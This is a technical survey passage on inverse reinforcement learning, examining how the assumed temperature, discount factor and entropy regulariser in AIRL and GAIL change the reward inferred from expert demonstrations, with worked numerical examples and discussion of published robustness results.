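In the economists' model, the person makes no mistakes. One time in ten, the second action really is better, for a reason the analyst didn't record. A high temperature can mean that the expert is unreliable, or that the expert is reliable and the data omit some of the reasons. Calling 1/α a rationality parameter assumes the first explanation. The second also better explains why the soft-optimal agent prefers to keep its options open. A traveller who takes the shared road can wait until the split to see which branch is better that day, and that is worth σ ln 2 on average.

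### Where the scale is harmless

Rescaling a reward doesn't change its best policy, so if we only want to rank actions or find that policy, a wrong temperature does no harm by itself.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling, and redistributing reward among an action's possible next states without changing the average. At a fixed temperature, shaping and redistribution don't change the behaviour that the maximum causal entropy model predicts, but scaling does. So someone who assumes temperature α′ when the true one is α recovers the true reward multiplied by α′/α, up to shaping and redistribution. This scaling doesn't change the ranking of policies.

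Skalse and Abate compare a learned reward with the true one using a distance that is unaffected by any of the three differences. They take the smallest equivalent reward, which removes shaping and redistribution, and then scale it to length one. For the 90/10 expert, the smallest equivalent rewards are 1.10 and −1.10 at temperature 1, and 10.99 and −10.99 at temperature 10. Both pairs scale to 0.71 and −0.71, so the distance between them is zero. A reward with the preference reversed is at the maximum distance of 1.

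This argument assumes that the learned reward can take any scale. If its size is limited, the temperature restricts which experts the model can fit, as it did for apprenticeship learning. *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Nakata, 2019), a small open-source implementation of AIRL, has such a limit. It normalises each layer of the reward network so that two states whose inputs are one unit apart can differ in reward by at most 1. Its discriminator also assumes a temperature of 1. Together, these settings prevent the model from fitting an expert who strongly prefers one state to a similar one.

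### Where the scale matters

Suppose an engineer takes the reward recovered from the 90/10 expert and adds an energy penalty of 1 for the first action. At an assumed temperature of 1, the recovered gap is 2.20, so the first action is still better by 1.20. At an assumed temperature of 0.1, the gap is 0.22, so the second action is better by 0.78. The robot's action therefore depends on the assumed temperature, even though the demonstrations are the same. The same problem arises when someone adds a safety penalty to a learned reward.

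Comparisons between people have the same weakness. Suppose Ann picks the first option 90% of the time, and Ben picks the second 99% of the time. At a common temperature of 1, Ann's recovered reward is 2.20 higher for the first option and Ben's is 4.60 higher for the second, so adding their rewards favours Ben's choice. But Ben may be more careful, which would mean a lower temperature, and if his were less than 48% of Ann's, the sum would favour her choice. Fitting everyone at the same temperature gives consistent people more weight, which might be reasonable, but it is a decision about how to weigh people's preferences that doesn't follow from the data.

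Training a new agent on the recovered reward requires choosing a temperature again. With a gap of 2.20 and an entropy weight of 2, the new agent takes the first action 75% of the time. With an entropy weight of 0.1, it almost always does. In longer tasks, a different temperature can also change which action is most likely. This happens in the earlier example of three routes from A to B if the route with its own road is better by 0.5. At temperature 1, having two continuations adds 0.69 to the value of the shared road, so the agent takes it 55% of the time. At temperature 0.5, this bonus falls to 0.35 and the agent takes the shared road 42% of the time, while an agent that simply maximises reward never takes it.

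Maps of learned rewards can be misread if we ignore the expert's temperature. For their small random decision processes, Fu and colleagues plot the true and recovered rewards side by side, after subtracting a constant from each so that their means agree. They don't correct for scale, and don't need to, because they give entropy a weight of 1 both in the model of the expert and in AIRL. If the demonstrators had acted at temperature 0.1, AIRL would have recovered a reward of 10 in the rewarded state instead of 1, but the pattern would be the same. They also plot the reward learned in the maze and point out how little shaping it contains. That map shows where the reward is higher, but its values don't measure how much the expert wanted to reach the goal compared with, say, avoiding effort.

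### AIRL's entropy weights

AIRL gives the policy the reward f − log π, which already includes entropy with a weight of 1. But Fu and colleagues also list separate entropy weights in their appendix: 1.0 for the maze and 0.1 for Ant, Swimmer and Half-Cheetah. They chose their settings by grid search, which means trying many combinations.

The appendix doesn't say how this regulariser combines with −log π. The policy optimiser may add it on top of −log π, which would fit the phrase "across all methods", since GAIL's reward has no −log π of its own. The total weight on entropy would then be 1.1 in the three locomotion tasks and 2 in the maze. The regulariser could instead replace −log π in the code, which would make the totals 0.1 and 1.

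The 90/10 expert who faces the same choice forever shows the effect of the total entropy weight, w. The best discriminator sets f to log π_E whatever the learner does, because there is only one state. The learner then maximises the average of f − w log π, so its odds of taking the first action are 9^(1/w). It takes the first action 88% of the time with w = 1.1, as in the earlier SAC example, and 75% of the time with w = 2. The recovered reward gap between the two actions is 2.20 in every case, so here the extra entropy makes the imitation less accurate without changing the recovered reward.

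With the two rooms it does nearly the opposite. The expert again enters room A 90% of the time and then waits there, with γ = 0.9. We give AIRL a reward on states and a shaping term, and let the discriminator and policy settle. If ℓ is the learner's log-odds of entering A, the difference in f at the doors is ln 9, and the difference in f between waiting in the two rooms is ln 9 − ℓ, which counts nine times. So

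w ℓ = ln 9 + 9( ln 9 − ℓ )

and therefore ℓ = 10 ln 9/(9 + w). A reward on states can produce this behaviour at temperature w only if room A is better than room B by wℓ/9 per step. The correct gap at temperature 1 is 0.244.

| Total entropy weight w | Repeated choice: first action | Two rooms: learner enters A | Two rooms: recovered gap per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 92.0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 91.8% | 0.027 |
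| 1 | 90% | 90.0% | 0.244 |
| 1.1 | 88% | 89.8% | 0.266 |
| 2 | 75% | 88.1% | 0.444 |

In the rooms, a learner that strays from the expert's behaviour also visits them at different rates, and the discriminator corrects it. The learner therefore imitates the expert well at every w, and the error appears in the recovered reward. The recovered gap is almost proportional to w, and it disappears at w = 0 because an ordinary maximiser mixes only between equally good options. The scale of a reward from AIRL thus depends on the entropy weight used to train the learner, which an experimenter may have chosen because it gave good scores.

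### What the released code does

In the open-source library `imitation`, the implementation of Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL) computes the discriminator's log-odds as Fu and colleagues define them, as the reward network's output minus log π. But the reward it passes to the policy is the network's output alone, so any entropy bonus has to come from the reinforcement learning algorithm that the user supplies. An example in the documentation trains AIRL on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, using PPO with an entropy coefficient of 0.0, which corresponds to w = 0.

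Nakata's program makes the same change. The discriminator subtracts log π but the policy's reward does not, and the suggested command sets PPO's entropy coefficient to 0.01. Fu and colleagues wrote neither program, so we can't tell from the code what they did. But the second reading of the appendix is plausible, since two other programmers implemented AIRL without −log π in the policy's reward.

An entropy coefficient in PPO is also not quite a temperature. PPO typically computes the entropy of the policy's choices in the states it has just visited and adds it to the loss, not to the return, so the agent has no incentive to seek out states with more options later. A coefficient of 1 would give the right answer for a single decision but would not reproduce the soft-optimal agent's preference for the shared road.

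None of this shows up in the returns. If the 90/10 expert's first action is worth 2.20 and the second is worth 0, the expert earns 1.98 per choice on average. A learner with w = 0 always takes the first action and earns 2.20, so it beats the expert without reproducing its behaviour. Someone testing the library on CartPole would reasonably conclude that it works, because the learner does balance the pole.

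The documentation for the imitation library warns that "The expert policy must be stochastic." Under the maximum-entropy model, no finite reward can explain an action that the expert never takes. The library checks that the learner's policy is stochastic, because it needs log π to compute the discriminator, but it cannot check the expert's.

### Sharing one temperature

We can make AIRL consistent at any temperature by using the same α in the discriminator and in the policy's reward:

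D = exp(f/α) / ( exp(f/α) + π ), with policy reward f − α log π

When the learner matches the expert, the recovered reward is f = α log π_E. If the same α is used throughout, the best policy for this f is π_E whatever the value of α, so the temperature changes only the scale of the reward. For the 90/10 expert, the recovered reward gap between the two actions is α ln 9.

Uchibe and Doya (2021), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, propose a more general version, which they call entropy-regularised imitation learning (ERIL). Their expert gains (1/κ) times the entropy of its policy and pays (1/η) times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the learner's current policy. The expert's action probabilities are then proportional to exp(βQ), where

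1/β = 1/κ + 1/η

and Q includes the log-probability under the learner's policy, weighted by 1/η. The temperature is therefore the sum of the two weights. The same κ and η appear in the discriminator. Letting η grow without limit removes the divergence term, and if we also leave out a second discriminator that compares only states, AIRL's form remains. As Uchibe and Doya point out, AIRL's discriminator has no such hyperparameters to set.

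Uchibe and Doya's model makes the odd assumption that the expert is penalized for departing from the learner's policy, and this affects the inferred values. They set κ = 1 and η = 10 in all their experiments, which gives a temperature of 1/κ + 1/η = 1.1. If the expert chooses between two outcomes 90/10, the inferred gap in value is 2.42 while the learner chooses at random. The gap falls to 2.20 once the learner matches the expert, because the expert then no longer departs from the learner's policy, so only 1/κ affects the final scale.

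Uchibe and Doya tested ERIL on six simulated bodies with experts trained by TRPO. ERIL needed less interaction with the environment than GAIL and the other methods they compared. On Ant, removing the shared hyperparameters from the discriminator slowed learning, which supports keeping the two halves of the algorithm consistent. But Uchibe and Doya set κ and η by hand, and they measured how quickly the learner's return improved without checking the size of the recovered reward, so the result doesn't show that the experts acted at a temperature of 1.1.

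Uchibe and Doya also applied ERIL to people balancing a pole, and they describe how to learn from several people at once by giving the networks a label for each person. The reward, value function and policy then depend on the label, but β and κ are the same for everyone. If one person's hand is steadier than another's, the method can only represent this as a difference in what the two people want.

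### What it takes to estimate a temperature

Determining the expert's absolute temperature requires information about the reward from outside the demonstrations. The simplest source is a choice with known stakes. If two options are identical except that one pays £1 more, and the expert takes the better one 75% of the time, then α = £1/ln 3 = £0.91, and the 90/10 preference between the doors is worth α ln 9 = £2. Knowing the range of the true reward would also be enough. If the true reward were known to be 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, and AIRL recovered a range of 10, the expert's temperature would be 0.1.

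This calibration assumes that the expert is equally reliable in both tasks. A person may make far fewer mistakes when choosing between two sums of money than when steering a robot arm with a joystick. The α estimated from the first task would then make the rewards inferred from the second too small.

The temperature is also hardest to estimate for careful experts. If somebody takes the better option 90% of the time, 100 choices give log-odds of about 2.20 with a standard error of 0.33, so we know the temperature to within about 15%. Somebody who takes the better option 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 100 choices. If they make none, the best-fitting temperature is zero, and the data only put an upper limit on the true value.

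With several demonstrators, we can estimate relative temperatures by assuming that they all have the same reward. If one person takes the better action 90% of the time and another 99%, the second person's temperature is 0.48 times the first's. We can partly test this assumption, because it implies that the second person's log-odds are 2.09 times the first's in every decision. Where the first person chooses 75/25, for example, the second should choose 91/9. If the ratio varies between decisions, their preferences differ by more than scale. Even if it holds, the second person might simply care 2.09 times as much about everything. IRLEED (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) gives each demonstrator a separate temperature and a separate bias in the reward, so that careless or mistaken demonstrators count less than good ones. It still needs a common reward to connect their recordings, and somebody still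 has to fix the overall scale.

One person's reliability may also vary from state to state. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the constant α with a weight function and learn it together with the reward or the policy. They aim to recover the expert's randomness, which they also call bounded rationality.

Inferring a temperature α(s) that varies by state requires a restriction on the reward. If the reward may be any function of state and action, every positive α(s) fits the expert's policy perfectly, with r(s,a) = α(s) log π_E(a|s). Suppose an expert chooses 90/10 at one junction and 60/40 at another. The expert may care less about the second choice or may be less reliable there. If we know that the reward depends only on distance and that the better road is a mile shorter at both junctions, the expert must be less reliable at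 the second, where the temperature is 5.4 times as high. The overall scale is still unknown, since doubling both the reward and α(s) everywhere leaves the policy unchanged.

When no such information is available, researchers often assume a value of β. If the learner can infer a reward of any size, a wrong β only rescales the reward. But many methods for learning from people start with a list of candidate rewards, each with a fixed size, and select the one that best explains the behaviour. With these methods, a wrong β can make the learner select the wrong candidate.

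Overestimating a person's rationality, β, can make a learner confident in the wrong reward after one mistake, while underestimating it slows learning. For example, a learner might start with two equally likely candidate rewards, one in which the first option is better by one point and one in which the second is. The first option is actually better, but the person, whose true β is 1, chooses the second by mistake. A learner that assumes β = 1 then gives the wrong candidate a probability of 73%. One that assumes β = 10 gives it 99.995%, because a person with that β would almost never make such a mistake. One that assumes β = 0.1 gives it 52% and will need many more observations to reach any conclusion.

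Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in 2022, using simulations and a study of real people. Overestimating the person's rationality could make the learned reward much worse. Estimating β from data for each type of feedback, such as demonstrations or comparisons between two options, gave better rewards than using a default value. This estimation requires calibration data in which the experimenter already knows what the person is trying to achieve.

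## What happens to the learned reward when the expert is not soft-optimal?

GAIL without an entropy term, and AIRL with a flexible enough network, can copy an expert who is not soft-optimal. But any reward inferred from that expert with the maximum-entropy model can be wrong, in a way that depends on the expert. If the expert always takes the best action, the inferred reward correctly ranks that action highest, but its margin over the other actions depends on the amount of data. If the expert sometimes slips at random but plans as if it never will, the inferred reward can reverse one of the expert's preferences. A systematic bias, such as short-sightedness, ends up in the reward as if it were something the expert wanted.

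### An expert who never varies

If an expert always takes the first of two actions, AIRL's f = log π_E should be 0 for the first action and minus infinity for the second, which no network can output. In practice, the difference between the two values stays finite because training stops or because a penalty keeps the network's outputs small.

To see what sets the gap, suppose we have n recorded choices, all of the first action, and fit the reward gap x by maximum likelihood with a penalty of (k/2)x². Setting the derivative to zero gives

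n / (1 + e^x) = k x

The solution depends only on the ratio n/k, not on the true reward. It is 1.63, 3.36 and 5.25 for n/k = 10, 100 and 1,000. Collecting ten times as many recordings therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty tenfold.

The agent still imitates the expert well. With a reward gap of 3.36, a soft-optimal agent takes the first action 97% of the time. But the learned reward may not rank the other actions correctly. If three actions have true rewards of 10, 9 and −100, the expert never takes the second or third, so the fit gives those two the same reward. If the first action were unavailable, an agent trained on this reward would choose between them with equal probability.

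### An expert who expects to choose perfectly later

The Boltzmann-rational expert described earlier chooses its current action noisily but plans as if all its later choices will be optimal. A soft-optimal expert expects its later choices to be random too, and counts that randomness as a benefit when it plans.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert at temperature 1 chooses between a cupboard with one item and a hall with four identical items, of which it may take one. Going to the hall is worth 1 more than going to the cupboard, so the expert goes there 73% of the time (log-odds of 1). Under the soft-optimal model, having four options adds ln 4 = 1.39 to the log-odds of choosing the hall. To fit the expert's log-odds of 1, the hall's inferred value relative to the cupboard must therefore be 1 − 1.39 = −0.39.

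An agent that only maximises this reward goes to the cupboard, which the expert avoided 73% of the time. A soft-optimal agent trained on the same reward in the same building still goes to the hall 73% of the time, so the imitation looks perfect. With three of the four items removed, that agent would choose the hall only 40% of the time, while the real expert would still choose it 73% of the time. The error also grows with the length of the task, so ten successive choices between two equally good options would add 6.93 to the model's value estimate.

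"Boltzmann-rational" means different things in different papers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, use it for the soft-optimal expert. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use it for an expert who values a later choice at its average Q under the expert's own noisy policy, with no entropy bonus. At temperature 1, a later choice between 0 and −2 is worth 0 to the expert in the hall example, 0.13 to the soft-optimal expert and −0.24 to Chan and colleagues' expert. Only Chan and colleagues' expert would take a detour to avoid a place where its own mistakes would lose it a lot of reward.

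### A short-sighted expert

Suppose the expert chooses between a prize of 2 immediately and a prize of 4 after three steps of waiting. The algorithm uses a discount factor of 0.9, under which the later prize is worth 4 × 0.9³ = 2.92, so waiting is better. The expert's choices are noisy exactly as in the soft-optimal model at temperature 1, but the expert discounts more steeply. We fix the early prize's value at 2 and use the algorithm to estimate the later one's.

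| Expert's own discount factor | How often it takes the early prize | Inferred value of the later prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29% | 4.00 |
| 0.85 | 39% | 3.37 |
| 0.7 | 65% | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 0.69 |

The later prize's true reward is 4 in every row. In the last row, the expert values it at 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, so the log-odds of taking the early prize are 1.5. The algorithm solves 2 − 0.729x = 1.5 and gets x = 0.69, so the expert's impatience appears in the learned reward as a lower value for the prize.

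When the two prizes are offered side by side, this expert takes the larger one 88% of the time, but a soft-optimal agent with the inferred reward takes it 21% of the time. AIRL's unrestricted f is just log π_E, which is −0.20 for taking the early prize and −1.70 for waiting, so it doesn't give a separate value for the prize. Using f produces an accurate copy of an impatient person, but anyone who reads it as a reward will also wrongly conclude that the person prefers the smaller prize.

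The second row is more reassuring because a small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the prize, and an agent that maximises the inferred reward still waits. Several theorems address whether this holds in general, and at first they seem to contradict one another.

### Which errors a model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) treats a behavioural model as a function that turns each reward into a policy. The algorithm assumes one such function, f, but the real expert follows another, g. With unlimited data, the algorithm receives the policy g(R), where R is the true reward, and returns a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R).

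They call f robust to misspecification with g when four conditions hold:

- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent too, so the model works when it is true.
- f can produce every policy that g can, so the algorithm never sees data that its model rules out.
- f and g differ.

Here, calling two rewards "equivalent" can mean that they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

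The model of a perfectly optimal expert is not robust to any misspecification, even under the weaker standard. It assumes that the expert takes every optimal action and no others. If the expert does anything else, the algorithm must return a reward with the wrong optimal actions. For example, if a driver has two equally good routes but always takes one out of habit, the algorithm will infer a reward under which the other route is worse.

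The Boltzmann-rational model does much better. Under the weaker standard, it tolerates an expert exactly when the expert takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best actions most often, with tied best actions equally likely. The expert who slips one time in ten qualifies. With the three actions worth 10, 9 and −100, that expert might choose them 90%, 5% and 5% of the time. The model would correctly identify the best action but would infer that the other two are equally good, which violates the stricter standard. Under that standard, the model tolerates only a wrong temperature.

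The maximum causal entropy model, which GAIL and AIRL inherit, is also robust only to a wrong temperature under the stricter standard. Under the weaker standard, it is robust to any expert whose policy is always soft-optimal for some reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of these experts, and they place the model's robustness between that of the other two. As the hall example shows, a soft-optimal expert's most likely action need not be its best one, so the model can infer the wrong reward from an expert whose most likely action is always the best. The Boltzmann-rational model can infer the wrong reward from a soft-optimal expert, so neither model is a safe replacement for the other.

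None of the three models is robust to wrong transition probabilities. They are also not robust to a wrong discount factor, unless actions have no effect on the next state. Limiting the possible rewards can remove some of these failures. For example, if only one transition has any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. But limiting the rewards doesn't otherwise enlarge the set of experts the models are robust to in any important way.

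### How large can the error be?

An all-or-nothing definition can't distinguish the second row of the table from the fourth. In 2024, Skalse and Abate therefore replaced "equivalent" with "at most ε apart", using the distance between rewards from the previous section, which runs from 0 to 1. Almost all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5 apart. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little according to the other.

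They prove that in any environment where actions have some effect, none of the three models can guarantee an error below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities differ even slightly from the expert's. The guarantee is then no better than it would be for two unrelated rewards.

Their explanation uses an agent that can reach a state directly or through an intermediate one. The detour is like a loan that pays 93 now and costs 100 one step later. An expert with a discount factor of 0.95 values the loan at 93 − 95 = −2 and, at temperature 1, declines it 88% of the time. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 learns a reward under which the loan is worth −2 at 0.9. Under the expert's true reward, the loan is worth 93 − 90 = 3 at 0.9, so the two rewards favor opposite choices.

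Switching the new agent to the correct discount factor may not help. Many rewards make the loan worth −2 at a discount factor of 0.9, including 88 now and −100 later, and −92 now and 100 later. At 0.95, the first is worth −7 and the second is worth 3, and the algorithm can't determine from the demonstrations which one to return.

Skalse and Abate's example for the transition probabilities is a slippery grid, where the action "right" moves the agent right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. A reward that gives 1 for each of these moves has the same average as one that gives −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal. If the two rewards also have equal averages for the other directions, no expert's behaviour on the slippery grid can show which of them it has. On a dry grid, where "right" always moves the agent straight, the first reward favours going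 right and the second favours going left.

GAIL and AIRL sample transitions by running the policy, so they don't need a transition model. This problem can still arise if the expert has false beliefs about what its actions do, or if the demonstrations were recorded on a different machine.

A third theorem shows that no continuous model of the expert, including the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models, can guarantee a distance below 1 when the expert's policy changes, however small the change. For example, at temperature 1, a soft-optimal expert choosing between actions with rewards of 100.02 and 100 takes the first action 50.5% of the time. With rewards of 99.98 and 100, it does so 49.5% of the time, so a bias of one percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. At that temperature, choosing the wrong action loses only 0.02 in reward. But if the expert is so unreliable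 that the temperature is 100, the same percentages correspond to a reward gap of 2.

These are worst-case results. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, a single pair of badly confused rewards breaks the guarantee, even if the model works for most others. The loan example depends on two payments that nearly cancel and are each about a hundred times the temperature. If the payments were 0.93 and 1, the expert would be almost indifferent and the mistake would lose at most 0.03. So the theorems show that a nearly correct model doesn't ensure a nearly correct reward, but not how often the error is large.

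### When the error is proportionate

Hong and colleagues also start with a negative result. For any environment with continuous actions, any set of recordings and any assumed model, they construct an expert who is very close to the model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. They raise the expert's probability of taking the recorded actions, and almost no nearby ones, when the reward has one particular value. A real person is unlikely to be biased in this way.

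Their good news is a bound. Let θ* be the parameters of the true reward and θ̃ the ones that maximise the model's likelihood. Then

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL( expert ‖ model )

where the divergence compares the expert's choices with the model's at the true reward, averaged over the states the expert visits. The constant c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the parameters change.

With unlimited data, we can prove this by bounding how much the model's average log loss rises when we move from the best-fitting θ̃ to θ*. The increase is at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² because of the curvature. It is at most the divergence, because no model can predict the expert with a lower loss than the expert's own probabilities.

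For the expert in the last row of the table, the divergence is 0.61 and c is 0.079 over the relevant range, so the bound allows a squared error of 15.4. The actual squared error is (4 − 0.69)² = 11.0. The inferred reward is badly wrong because the model predicts that the expert will take the early prize 29% of the time, when the actual rate is 82%.

The bound depends on the curvature assumption, which can fail even for sensible behaviour. The assumption is roughly that once raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further does not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid where going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also assume that only one reward fits the data, so the theorem does not cover a free network like AIRL's f.

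They also bound the divergence itself for a short-sighted expert, by a multiple of the difference between the two discount factors. This bound is hard to use in practice. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, it is 40, while an expert's divergence from a coin toss can't exceed 0.69.

The bound is compatible with the failures in the previous section. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique reward and for measuring the plain distance between parameters, since two rewards can be close by that measure and still imply opposite preferences, as 100.02 and 99.98 do. But when the reward has one meaningful parameter, such as the size of a prize, the plain distance is a reasonable measure, and knowing the form of the reward removes much of the ambiguity behind the loan example.

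The experiments by Hong and colleagues are of this simple kind. In three small grid worlds, the only unknown was the reward at the goal. The simulated experts either discounted too steeply or underestimated a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the only unknown was the pad's horizontal position. In all cases, the reward error was smaller when the divergence was smaller, and the researchers saw no sudden failures.

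They also collected Lunar Lander flights from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a behavioural clone on all the flights and used it as the expert. The assumed model of the expert was a mixture of a near-optimal player and this clone, and the error in the inferred pad position fell as the clone's share rose.

I find this encouraging but limited. The mixture is exactly right when the clone's share reaches 100%, so the error had to fall eventually. The useful finding is that it fell steadily as the share grew. Outside an experiment, nobody has a correct model of the person to mix in, and a pad's position is much easier to infer than an unknown reward over states and actions.

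### Biases can also reveal preferences

Chan and colleagues studied reward inference when the algorithm is given the expert's bias. They simulated biased experts by altering parts of the Bellman equation. Some experts discounted too steeply, some underrated losses or gains, and some overestimated the probability of good outcomes. These last experts resemble the optimistic agent that the transition-weighted model describes. The algorithm then computed the probability of each candidate reward.

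In 20 random environments with 10 states and 64 candidate rewards, a correctly modelled expert with a bias could reveal more about its reward than a perfectly rational one. This was true at some strength of every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses. A rational expert can reveal less because it may behave the same way under many rewards. Random noise helps for the same reason. An expert who always takes the better action reveals only which action it prefers, while how often a noisy expert takes each action also reveals how strong the preference is, relative to the temperature.

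In a simulated driving task with four candidate rewards, the drivers planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. Guessing among four equally likely rewards gives a log loss of ln 4 = 1.386. The algorithm's loss was 1.383 for the drivers who planned 7 steps ahead, so their driving gave almost no information about their reward. For those who planned 3 steps ahead, the loss was 0.690. Some of these short-sighted drivers swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, while the others always merged in the same way.

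This advantage depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues instead treated biased experts as noisily rational, with β = 10, inference could do worse than ignoring the demonstrations. In the two-prize example, suppose there are two equally likely candidate rewards, one in which the later prize is worth 4 and one in which it is worth 1, and an expert with a discount factor of 0.5 takes the early prize eight times in ten. Under a soft-optimal model with a discount factor of 0.9, the false candidate then comes out about 290 times as likely as the true one. The true candidate's probability falls from 50% to 0.3%, so ignoring the demonstrations would have given a better estimate.

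Part of the damage in these experiments probably came from the high β, which makes mistakes improbable under the model, so each one has a large effect on the inferred reward. An algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was also better than assuming none. All these experts were simulated, though, and a real person may have several biases at once.

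### Human demonstrations

Most of the experiments on GAIL and AIRL described so far used experts trained by reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate cite a large comparison from 2021 as evidence that people behave differently from such experts. The comparison covered more than 50 design choices in adversarial imitation and over 500,000 trained agents, with demonstrations from both people and trained policies. The source of the demonstrations strongly affected how well imitation worked and changed which design choices worked best. The comparison's conclusion was that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones.

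This is a good reason to distrust settings chosen on synthetic experts, including the entropy weights discussed earlier. But we can't tell from it which assumption people violate. They might be biased, or they might respond to something missing from the recorded state, which would cause trouble for GAIL even without an entropy term. We also can't tell whether the learned rewards are right by comparing how well the trained agents perform.

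The pouring robot from guided cost learning comes closer to testing a reward learned from people. Its final learned cost transferred poorly to new cup positions. The human demonstrators may not have been soft-optimal, but a flexible network trained on so few demonstrations could give the same result even with a perfectly soft-optimal expert.

Imitation can also fail when the discriminator learns something true about the expert's reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop ball game, trained GAIL with PPO to play against the ball. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68 and its accuracy at 55–60%, close to the 0.69 and 50% expected from random guessing. This would normally suggest a good match, but the resulting play was poor. Yet when the experimenters varied the distance between the player's peg and the ball, the discriminator's output fell steadily as the distance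 grew. The expert's training reward included a term for staying near the ball.

The expert appears to have been a trained policy, so the experimenters could compare the learned reward with the one used to train it. They warn that the discriminator may have distinguished the expert from the learner by the size of their movements alone, so its preference for staying near the ball doesn't explain why the learner played badly. With a human expert, they would have had no reward term to compare that preference with, and couldn't have distinguished a habit of hovering near the ball from a wish to be there.

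## Can the entropy assumption be replaced inside adversarial imitation?

The derivations of GAIL and AIRL still work when another strictly concave bonus replaces entropy, and the learner can still copy the expert. However, the replacement changes the reward we infer from the copied behaviour. For the 90/10 expert, the reward gap between the two actions shrinks from 2.20 to 0.80 under one alternative bonus and can reverse sign under another.

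### Which steps depend on Shannon entropy

The entropy used so far, −Σ p log p, is Shannon entropy. In Ho and Ermon's derivation of GAIL, it ensures that each cost has a single best response, as would any bonus that is strictly concave in the occupancy measure. Replacing Shannon entropy in AIRL also requires replacing the log π term in the discriminator.

With Shannon entropy, the trajectory formula exp(reward)/Z holds in a deterministic environment because the logarithm turns a product of action probabilities into a sum. With other bonuses, the formula does not hold in general, and two trajectories with equal reward can have different probabilities. In the earlier example of three equally good routes from A to B, Shannon entropy gives each route a probability of 1/3. Tsallis entropy, which for a single decision is half of 1 − Σ p², gives 37.5% to the route with its own road and 31.25% to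 each of the other two. Finn and colleagues' trajectory discriminator is therefore specific to Shannon entropy, but the discriminators for single state-action pairs can be generalised to other bonuses.

### A reward for any regulariser

Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model an expert who maximises

E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(S_t,A_t) − Ω(π(·|S_t)) ) ]

where the regulariser Ω is any strongly convex function of the action probabilities. Setting Ω to minus the Shannon entropy gives back the maximum-entropy model at temperature 1. Write Ω′(a) for the derivative of Ω with respect to the probability of action a, evaluated at the expert's policy. Then the expert is the only optimal policy for the reward

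t(s,a; π_E) = Ω′(a) − Σ_b π_E(b|s) Ω′(b) + Ω(π_E(·|s))

To see why, suppose some other policy π collects this reward and pays the regulariser. In each state its average payoff is

−[ Ω(π) − Ω(π_E) − Σ_a Ω′(a) ( π(a|s) − π_E(a|s) ) ]

The bracket is a Bregman divergence, the height of Ω at π above its tangent at π_E. It is zero when π = π_E and positive otherwise. The expert therefore gets zero in every state, and any other policy gets less than zero wherever it differs from the expert. The argument doesn't use transition probabilities, so it also holds in random environments.

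For Shannon entropy, Ω′(a) is log π_E(a|s) + 1. The last two terms of the formula then sum to −1, so the formula reduces to log π_E(a|s), the function that AIRL learns. The Bregman divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With other regularisers, the same behaviour gives different reward gaps. The third row below uses −Σ p cos(90° × p), a regulariser from the experiments by Jeon and colleagues.

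| Regulariser | Expert 60/40 | Expert 90/10 | Expert 99/1 | Expert always takes the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | infinite |
| Tsallis | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 or more |
| Cosine | 0.61 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 2.57 or more |

The Shannon and cosine regularisers happen to give the same estimate, to two decimal places, of how much the 90/10 expert cares about the choice. An expert who chooses 99/1 cares roughly twice as much as that under Shannon entropy, but 15% more under the cosine. As before, potential shaping gives other rewards that explain the same policy, so t is one solution among many.

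### Training with another regulariser

To learn t from samples, Jeon and colleagues generalise AIRL. Their discriminator's log-odds are r(s,a) − t(s,a; π), where r is the reward network and t comes from the learner's current policy. The best r is

t(s,a; π) + log( ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a) )

with both occupancy measures scaled to sum to one. Once the learner matches the expert, the second term vanishes and r is the reward we wanted.

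Before that point Shannon entropy has an advantage. In AIRL, t is log π, which cancels the log π inside the second term, so the network can represent the 90/10 expert's log-probabilities while the learner is still choosing at random. With Tsallis entropy the terms don't cancel, so the network's reward gap starts at 2.20 against a random learner and falls to 0.80 only when the learner matches the expert. A full policy update on the early reward would make the learner take the first action every time, whereas the same update in AIRL would bring the learner to 90/10.

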